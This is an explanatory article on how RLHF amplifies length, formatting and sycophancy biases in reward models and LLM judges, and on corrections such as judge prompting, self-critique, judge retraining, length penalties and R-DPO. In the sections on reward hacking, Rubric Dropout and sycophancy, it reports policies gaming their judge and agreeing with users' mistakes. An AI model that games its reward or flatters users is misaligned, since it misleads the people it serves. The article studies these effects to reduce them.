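# Removing length and style effects from AI judge rewards before policy optimization

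## What does an AI judge reward besides quality, and how does training enlarge it?

Most developers of chat models first train a model to continue text from a very large collection, then to imitate example answers. In a later stage, the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known version of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scoring model has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. RLHF can be used for tasks such as advice, summaries and essays, where no program can check whether an answer is right. But scoring models also reward length, formatting or a confident tone, so a score is only a proxy for quality, and training turns a small preference of this kind into a strong tendency in the chat model. Researchers have tried to remove these effects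 by instructing the scoring model to ignore length, penalizing extra words, subtracting an estimate of the length effect, redesigning or retraining the scoring model, giving it a rubric, or combining several scoring models.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and the starting policy is that model before this stage of training. In each round, the policy receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. An AI judge, meaning any model whose score serves as the reward, scores each answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly PPO or GRPO, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

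If the judge's score were the only term in the objective, the policy would drift towards whatever text scores highest, including text that no reader wants. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the policy now writes and multiplied by a weight β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and reduces the influence of the judge's score.

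An AI judge can be a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers to give each answer a single score. In the usual (Bradley–Terry) form, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to the other. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a training loop that uses an LLM judge. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compares neighbours around a ring, which takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs. Each answer appears once in each position, so any bias toward the first or second position cancels out. Separate reward terms cover repetition, consistent use of one script, and the length of the model's reasoning. The developers evaluated the policy at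 step 20 to limit drift, although the judge gave a different checkpoint a higher score.

### What the score contains besides quality

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term, and noise. The bias term includes verbosity and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). The paper defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias term during training. A surface cue is a feature that contributes to the bias term because the judge rewards it beyond what it adds to quality.

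AI judges can reward many cues besides quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence linking reward to length, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. It also cites an experiment in which Leng and colleagues appended a higher stated confidence to otherwise identical answers and reward models scored them higher. In another, Wang and colleagues rewrote answers without changing their length and scored the rewrites with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and a strong LLM judge. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that the LLM judge marked down. These included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official, and invented supporting details. The LLM judge can also be wrong, and Wang and colleagues cautioned that a policy does not necessarily learn every bias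 its reward model has.

Some of the preference for longer answers comes from the people whose choices train reward models. Always picking the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference collection, compared with 50% for random picks. This preference is mild, and part of it may reflect real differences in quality.

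### How a small preference becomes a habit

Mathematicians can solve the training objective exactly if they ignore the practical limits of training. For a prompt x and an answer y, with π0 for the starting policy and r for the judge's score, the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by an exponential of its score divided by β. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, equally good and equally likely at the start, and the judge scores the longer one 0.2 higher. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.2/0.05 = 4, and e⁴ is about 55. The odds become about 55 to 1, so the policy writes the longer answer 98% of the time. The KL penalty only weakly limits this shift, which raises the average score by 0.096 and adds a penalty of 0.030. Dropping the short answer altogether would raise the score by 0.100 with a penalty of 0.035. That is a slightly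 smaller net gain, so the short answer still appears in about one reply in 55.

A gap of 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale means the judge prefers the longer answer in only 55% of comparisons. Training on this slight preference has produced a policy that almost never writes the short answer.

The formula contains only the total score, so a gap of 0.2 has the same effect whether it came from better content or from padding. Raising β to 0.2 lowers the odds for that gap to 2.7 to 1, as would dividing every score by four. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Real training runs stop early and use limited models, so the formula shows which way training pushes the policy but doesn't predict where a given run will end.

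Researchers often replace training with best-of-N, which takes less compute. They draw N answers from the starting policy and keep the one the judge scores highest. In the example, a short answer is kept only if every draw is short. With N = 6 that happens 1 time in 64, so the odds are 63 to 1 in favor of a long answer. But best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a score gap of 0.002 would give the same odds, whereas the trained policy at β = 0.05 would barely change. The two methods therefore agree more reliably on the direction of the shift than on its size.

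### Amplification, and how to score a correction

Amplification is the growth of a surface cue from the starting policy to the trained policy, caused by optimizing the judge's score. For length, it is the average length of the trained policy's answers minus that of the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that under the optimal policy this growth has an exact form. Let c be the cue. For each prompt,

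growth of c = Cov(c, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where both the covariance and the average run over the starting policy's answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight.) When optimization is weak, the right-hand side is close to Cov(c, r)/β. A cue therefore grows if, among the answers the starting policy already gives, those with more of it tend to score higher. It also needs room to vary. If the starting policy nearly always writes the short answer, or nearly always the long one, the covariance is close to zero and even a tilted judge changes little at first.

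To score a correction, researchers can train the same starting policy twice, once against the uncorrected judge and once against the corrected one, and compare how much the cue grows. If answers grow from 200 to 300 tokens under the first judge and from 200 to 230 under the second, the correction has removed 70% of the amplification. Quality must be measured separately, using people, checkable facts or a judge that took no part in training. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction must be assessed on both the cue and quality, in the answers the trained policy produces. Answers that are shorter but also worse would mean that the correction removed real signal, which is overcorrection.

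Many corrections subtract something from the scores and narrow their spread, which complicates this comparison. Halving every score in the two-answer example would cut the odds from 55:1 to about 7:1 without removing any bias, and it would weaken the pull towards good answers equally. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask for the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares training on preference pairs labelled by an uncorrected reward model with training on pairs labelled by a corrected one. It trains two models, Gemma2 and Llama3, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without scoring new answers during training. With the uncorrected reward model, both came to write longer answers with more bold text and more paragraph breaks. With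 the corrected one, the paper reports no significant growth in these features. It illustrates this with sample answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, but samples show the direction of an effect better than its size.

### A test: agreement with a user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a judge's bias on a fixed set of answers predicts the effect of optimization. They used factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief. In one, the user asks, "Can muscle turn into fat if you don't exercise?" and guesses yes. In other prompts, the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to correct it in the other 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

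Correcting answers scored higher on average than agreeing ones on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no less prone to favoring agreement.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and rarer where it had favoured correction. These opposite effects are easy to miss in an average. They also found that a public checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model across the full set.

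Some of the agreement in this result is built in, since the reward model that measured the tilt also did the selecting. But the experiment also found that the tilt carried over from one model's answers to another's. A more serious objection, which the authors raise, is that the experiment did not control for length or tone. Answers written under an instruction to be supportive may also sound warmer and more assured, so the measured gap could partly be a preference for encouraging prose.

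A judge's average tilt also reliably predicts the effect of training only when optimization is weak. In a case like those Shapira and colleagues construct, every agreeing answer scores 1, while a correcting answer scores 0 nine times in ten and 2 the tenth time. Agreement has the higher average, and training increases it for any β above about 0.46. Below that value, optimization is strong enough that the rare correcting answers with a score of 2 dominate the exponential weighting, and agreement falls.

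### A verbal habit traced to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents amplification in its own deployed product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company later found the words concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

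OpenAI then used outputs from the training runs to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This small preference was an unintended by-product of rewarding playfulness, and training enlarged it, as it usually does.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI's explanation is that rewarded outputs entered later training data, and the model learned the habit again by imitating them. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the same habit.

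The account omits the size of the reward difference and the kind of judge that produced it, and OpenAI did not retrain a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The 175% figure compares ChatGPT before and after a product launch, which is less controlled than comparing a policy with its own starting point. The within-task comparison is the account's strongest evidence about cause.

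### Length that carries information

Most answers lose nothing when a mention of a goblin is removed. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer reply may contain a step that a shorter one omits, a needed warning or a second interpretation of the question, in which case it deserves a higher score. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that much of the apparent gain from RLHF was a gain in length, but this does not mean that every added sentence is waste.

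The findings that Lamparth and colleagues collect are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that part of the link between reward and length reflects real content. Zhao and colleagues found that the rise in reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, as expected if later words add less. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO against a rubric and had other judges rate its answers without one. Compared with its starting point, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher on completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows why length alone is a poor measure of success, since the extra material was partly what readers ask for and the answers were still worse overall.

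Shortening answers can also do harm. Bu and colleagues tested two ways of weakening the link between length and reward, and both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer answer. So a correction that returns answers to their original length may not have removed a bias. It may have cut the useful additions and kept the padding.

### Which judges the evidence covers

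Most experiments on these corrections use trained reward models rather than LLM judges. The 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed come from preference learning, where the reward is either a model fitted to human or machine choices or implicit in DPO. The results may not carry over unchanged to LLM judges, because a judge often returns a ranking or a coarse grade, which discards the size of its preference, and can respond to length differently than human annotators do.

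*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from an LLM judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. A stronger judge also graded the answers throughout training but supplied no reward. The paper concludes that the policies were learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses.

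## Can a judge be told or retrained to ignore length and style?

The easiest correction is to change the judge's prompt. An LLM judge already reads instructions about what to compare, so a developer can add a sentence telling it not to count length or formatting. This requires no training and no adjustment to the judge's scores afterward.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested such warnings on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. To test formatting bias, they took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each. Another model rewrote the incorrect solution in textbook style, with headed steps, typeset equations and a boxed result, and the correct one as plain text. In the warning, the researchers described formatting bias, told the judge to check the calculations and added that "a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong".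 They measured accuracy as the share of 500 pairs in which the judge picked the correct solution.

Warning the judges about formatting did not help. Accuracy went from 97.6% to 96.8% for Claude, from 95.2% to 94.6% for gpt-oss and from 91.2% to 90.8% for Gemma. These drops are too small to count as harm (0.4 points is two pairs). A similar warning about length raised Claude's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered that of the other two by a point or less. A warning about fabricated citations raised accuracy by 12 points for Claude and gpt-oss and by 24 for Gemma. The judges had little room to improve on formatting, but that can't explain the result for length, where Gemma started at 76.4% and fell to 75.4%.

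In these tests, a judge can ignore the presentation by redoing the calculation. Presentation may influence it more when it judges advice or essays, which it can't check this way.

### Measuring bias on equally good answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the bias on pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. Five judges took part, all in runs from April to June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Each returned A, B or tie. For every cue, the bias score is

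b = P(judge picks the answer with the cue) − P(judge picks the other answer)

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and ties pull it towards zero. To measure style bias, Soumik used 50 answers that existed both in markdown (headings, bullets, bold text) and in plain prose with the same content, and showed each pair in both orders. Style bias ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without ties, a score of 0.76 means the markdown version won 88% of the time. Position bias, measured by showing the judge two identical answers, was never above 0.04.

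Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some of this preference might be legitimate. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which slot held the markdown version. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The human rate is uncertain because there were only two annotators, who agreed on only 53% of pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points, which is too small to explain the gap between the humans and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) but makes the gap for Llama (73%) doubtful. The preference also depended on the topic, with Claude always choosing markdown for maths but showing no net preference in creative writing. A blanket instruction to ignore formatting could therefore discard a real advantage in technical answers.

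Testing how a judge treats length takes two kinds of answer pairs, because a longer answer may be padded or more complete. In an expansion pair, a model lengthens an answer without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. A judge that picks the longer version is rewarding filler. For truncation pairs, Soumik cut thorough answers of about 485 words to roughly 40% of their length, so the longer version is better. A judge that likes length and a judge that recognizes quality will both pick it, so truncation pairs can't reveal a length bias, but they show whether a judge that resists filler also marks down useful detail.

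On the 50 expansion pairs, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12, so Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. On the 25 truncation pairs, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude picked it every time, so it was penalizing padding when it favored the shorter versions of the expansion pairs.

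The scores are coarse, since one reversed verdict moves them by 0.04. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik counted preferences by actual length, which is correct for measuring the effect of length, but in those pairs the longer answer is the original, not a padded one. The paper still lists a preference for concise answers in all five judges among its main claims, although the length-based scores contradict this.

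### Step-by-step reasoning and swapped order

Soumik then changed the judging procedure and measured how often each judge matched human votes on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. A step-by-step prompt made the judge write an analysis before its verdict. A swap ran the judge twice with the answers in opposite order, kept the verdict if both runs agreed, and otherwise recorded a tie. A combined strategy added a list of scored criteria to the step-by-step analysis and ran that prompt in both orders. None of these procedures included an instruction to ignore length or formatting, although Soumik recommends one for formatting.

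| Judge | Style bias, plain prompt | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, step by step | Length bias, combined | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement with people, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
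| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. The gains for Claude and Flash remained significant in both of Soumik's statistical tests after correction for the 20 comparisons, but Llama's did not. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7 points. No strategy added more than about two points for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, which is within noise because a test on 400 pairs can reliably detect only gains of at least 4 or 5 points.

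Better agreement did not mean less surface bias. Under the combined strategy, four of the five judges moved towards longer answers on the expansion pairs, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away. Claude, whose agreement improved most, went from slightly preferring the shorter answer to slightly preferring the longer one, and its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Soumik suggests that an elaborate prompt leads the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but it raised GPT-4o's length bias from about zero to +0.26.

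Some of the improved agreement may come from ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but under the plain prompt every judge except Claude called only 3–4% ties. The combined strategy raised that to 16–21%, and a tie counts as correct only when people also called one. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o added just as many and their agreement barely improved.

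Judging each pair in both orders cancels position bias, which was already negligible in these judges, and turns unstable verdicts into ties. It doesn't directly address length, because the longer answer is longer in either position. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.7 points from swapping and the others gained 3 or fewer. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, swapping lowered accuracy for every judge. GPT-4o lost 11.1 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.5 and Llama 6.5, all statistically significant after correction, while Claude lost 4 and Flash 1.5. A tie is always wrong on such pairs, so each time the two runs disagreed, the procedure discarded a verdict that might have been right. Step-by-step reasoning did much better on LLMBar, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and lowering no judge's accuracy.

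If a judge's preference changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order, the comparison can be scored as a tie. In policy training, a tie gives both answers the same reward, so the comparison doesn't push the policy toward either one. Swapping the order would therefore filter out the judge's least stable preferences, including some that reflect quality, but it would not remove a consistent preference for markdown.

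### A critique and a second judgement

Yin and colleagues also tried intervening after the verdict, using a procedure they call self-debiasing, instead of warning the judge beforehand. The judge first gives a verdict. The same model then receives the question, the answers, the verdict and a description of one bias, and reasons about whether that bias affected the choice. The judge reads this critique and decides again.

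The tests of self-debiasing covered seven biases: length, formatting, answer order, majority opinion, emotional tone, fabricated citations and confident phrasing. Across three judges, self-debiasing beat the plain prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss on answer order, where consistency between the two orders fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. On length, accuracy rose from 94.0% to 98.6% for Claude, from 95.0% to 95.8% for gpt-oss and from 76.4% to 91.6% for Gemma, which was the largest gain in the tests. On formatting, where the warning had failed, all three judges improved by between 0.8 and 4.4 points.

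A critique improves accuracy on length more when it names the biases to check for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict, accuracy on length was 94.8%, barely above the plain prompt. A critique that listed all seven biases, without indicating which one applied, reached 97.8%. The general critique therefore lost most of the gain on length, though for several of the other biases the results support the paper's conclusion that a general critique is nearly as good as a specific one.

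A separately trained critic had a similar limitation. RBD-8B, which other researchers fine-tuned to detect four biases, including length but not formatting, improved all three judges on length but made them all worse on formatting, where Gemma fell from 91.2% to 88.6%.

Self-critique was weakest on fabricated citations, where it corrected 28 of the 106 pairs Claude had misjudged under the plain prompt. The simple warning corrected 62. In one example, the question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but found no bias in its verdict for the answer citing it, because that answer addressed the question more directly. A judge could defend a padded answer in much the same way, by calling it more thorough.

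The formatting test also can't detect overcorrection, because the polished solution is always the incorrect one. A judge that always picked plain text would score 100%. Each decision takes three model calls instead of one, which adds to the cost. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy agreed with people most often and cost about $0.001 per comparison, against $0.015 for Claude with the same strategy.

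### Retraining the judge

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models for twelve biases. They measured the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after they added a cue favouring the worse answer. Length overturned 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 74% of those of Auto-J-13B, which was fine-tuned for judging. Overall, the four fine-tuned LLM judges had 24–42% of their correct verdicts overturned, against 10–12% for the strongest general models, so training a model to judge doesn't by itself make it robust.

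Zhou and colleagues therefore trained judges on examples that contained the cues. They had GPT-4o add rejected answers with subtle errors and a prominent surface cue to ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o then checked that the original preferred answer was still better, and they discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed. They trained the LLM judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first on a small set of worked examples and then with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts.

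Training with added cue examples cut the share of correct verdicts that a cue overturned from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples cut it to 20.7%, so about six points of the improvement came from ordinary judge training and ten from the cue examples. These figures are averages over all twelve biases, so the improvement for length alone may be larger or smaller. The judge trained with cue examples also scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four general tests of judging than the one trained without them. Adding more cue examples did not make the judge more robust and reduced its general performance further. With equal numbers of cue and ordinary pairs, cues overturned 11.9% of correct verdicts, and agreement on one general test, RMB, had fallen from 61.6% to 53.2%.

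The judge may also have learned to penalize the cues. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with a cue added to the worse answer, whereas a judge that ignored the cue would score about the same on both. All 18 existing judges scored lower with the cue present, so the test did not simply become easier. The judge could have learned this from its training data, where for most of the biases the cue appeared only in rejected answers, so treating it as a sign of a bad answer could earn reward. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues retrained with a different method show the same pattern, and one rose from 77.2% to 83.7%. Training on rewards from such a judge could lead a policy to avoid headings and detail even where readers want them.

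In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters in three stages. The judges first learned to apply explicit criteria. They then trained by DPO on pairs of judgements, in which the preferred judgement was meant to stay the same when the order, length or formatting of the answers changed. Finally, GRPO rewarded consistency between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them. The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of PandaLM's test pairs, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from.

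Most of that gain remained without the stage aimed at surface bias, with agreement still at 75.7%. The stage added 1.2 points on a second benchmark and 3.4 on the developers' own. These agreement figures don't isolate length or formatting bias. The preferred judgements also came from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the judge in training or a weaker one, so the stage may have taught better judging in general. The judge's single scores and comparisons still disagreed about a third of the time (agreement rose from 60.6% to 65.5%), so a developer who audits the judge on comparisons and then trains on single scores could see different biases.

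### No policy in the loop

None of these four studies trained a policy against its corrected judge. They show that the judge grades a fixed set of answers more fairly, but they don't measure how much training would amplify any remaining bias. A policy in training also writes new answers, which may contain cues that the warning or retraining data didn't cover. RBD-8B's failure on formatting is a small example of the trouble this could cause.

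A partial correction may do little, even on the cue it targets. Suppose a judge gives 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average reward gap between a padded and an unpadded answer of equal quality is then exactly Soumik's bias score. The combined strategy cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's length bias from 0.40 to 0.32. If the gap were the same on every prompt, both answers started out equally likely and β = 0.05, the odds of the padded answer under the optimal policy would be about 3,000 to 1 before the correction and 600 to 1 after it, so the policy would pad more than 99% of the time in both cases. Real gaps vary between prompts, so these odds are only an illustration. Keeping them below 2 to 1 would require a gap under 0.035, which is smaller than any length bias in the table above.

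## What happens when long answers are penalised?

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and penalise the policy for length, either by subtracting from the score for every token or by adding a length term to the training loss. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward in RLHF came from length, and then tried several ways of limiting length.

### How much of the reward came from length

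Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three collections of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open questions, and Stack contains answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, using a prompt that asked for unhelpful output, for example, to produce the worse one. The models' average answer length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

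To find out whether the reward had risen for any other reason, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the starting and trained policies within each bucket b:

non-length gain = Σ_b w_b · (mean reward of trained policy in b − mean reward of starting policy in b)

The weight w_b is the share of all answers that fall in the bucket. A policy that had only learned to write longer answers would have a non-length gain of zero. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 and the non-length gain was 0.02, about 2% of the rise. The non-length gain was 27% of the rise on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting policy's answers were already near the token limit and could not get much longer.

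The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because the two policies' answers barely overlapped in length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not attributed to length rose to 15%. The method also counts useful additions as length gains, so the other 98% didn't necessarily come from padding.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

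R*(y) = 1 − |n/L − 1|

Here n is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target length (156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD). A group of LLM judges, used in place of human raters, preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained on a real reward model, the rates were 58%, 58% and 63%.

Any bias toward length in these judges can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer text than the length-trained policy did on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the length-trained policy lengthened its answers by adding description. When it was trained without the KL penalty, its win rates fell to 53% and 51%. They concluded that the reward models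 had learned only shallow features of human preference, and that it isn't possible to tell from a higher win rate what has improved.

### Penalties and balanced data in the same experiments

Their length penalty changed the reward to

R′ = R + (1 − n/N)·σ

where N is close to the starting policy's average length and σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. An answer of N tokens keeps its score, and one twice as long loses one standard deviation. They also tried tripling the KL penalty, dropping overlong answers from the updates, and rescaling the rewards to a running mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The table gives the average length in tokens and, in brackets, how often the LLM judges preferred the answers to those from standard PPO. A dash marks a run that failed or has no reported result.

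| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Tripled KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Long answers dropped | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length-balanced pairs | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
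| Added mismatched pairs | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

The length penalty worked only on RLCD, where it removed 63% of the amplification but lost about half of the improvement in win rate over the starting policy. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward never rose during training. Other versions, such as a penalty that starts at a threshold, failed in similar ways. The WebGPT failure makes sense if nearly all the available reward came from length. The Stack failure is harder to explain, because more than half of the gain there came from other sources.

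Rescaling did better on WebGPT than any explicit length penalty. It contains no length term, yet it removed 78% of the length amplification and hardly changed the win rate. Shorter answers are therefore weak evidence that a length penalty has corrected a length bias, because changing the strength of optimization can also shorten them.

Length balancing changes the reward model's training data. The longer answer is labelled as better in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for every size of length gap, the longer answer won as often as it lost. The within-prompt correlation between score and length, measured among eight answers to the same prompt, then fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD.

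Accuracy fell too, from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD. Some loss is expected and harmless, since a model can gain accuracy by using length when the labels favour longer answers. But 52.6% is barely better than chance, which suggests that the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length, or that the smaller data set left it too little to learn from.

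Balancing worked on Stack. The trained policy wrote shorter answers than the initial policy, and the judges still preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. This is the best result in the table, and a judge's preference for long answers can't explain it.

To find out why length bias remained after the RLCD data was balanced, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. The model's confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. In most of the few pairs it learned easily, the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. Balancing the data overall doesn't help much if the easily learned pairs still favour longer answers.

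Adding mismatched pairs avoided the loss of accuracy. In these pairs, a rejected answer to the right question counts as better than a preferred answer to a different question. The within-prompt correlation dropped to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy held or rose slightly on all three datasets. The policies' answers still grew longer, though, and on RLCD they grew more than under standard PPO.

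### A fixed price per token

A simpler penalty charges the same amount for every token:

R′(x,y) = R(x,y) − λ·n/100

At λ = 4, fifty extra tokens lower an answer's reward by 2 points. The effect of that depends on how spread out the judge's scores are, which is why Singhal and colleagues tied their penalty to σ. Under the optimal policy, the penalty multiplies the probability of an n-token answer by exp(−λn/(100β)), so each additional token reduces that probability by the same factor, whatever the token contributes.

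Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against an open reward model, using length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each. As λ rose, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy's stated confidence went up. The runs without a penalty kept the starting model's TriviaQA accuracy, so the loss came from the penalty and not from RLHF in general.

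### A length term in the DPO loss

DPO learns directly from preference pairs, so there is no reward score from which to subtract a length penalty. It still lengthens answers. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, answers grew from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) worked out where a per-token penalty belongs in the loss, and the resulting method is called R-DPO.

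The derivation starts from the usual training objective with the reward r replaced by r − αn, where α is the price of a token. The optimal policy is then π0·exp((r − αn)/β), up to a constant. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + αn + a constant for the prompt

The first term is the implicit reward, written r̂ below, which the policy's own probabilities define. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

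−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where σ now stands for the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The length term enters with a plus sign, yet it acts as a penalty. If the preferred answer is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, and the policy has less to learn from that pair. Take α = 0.01 and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At the start of training, the pair's weight in the update drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

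Park and colleagues tested the loss with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a data set of chatbot dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. In the dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Despite this small gap, plain DPO produced answers about twice as long as either average. With the length term, answers were only slightly longer than the starting policy's.

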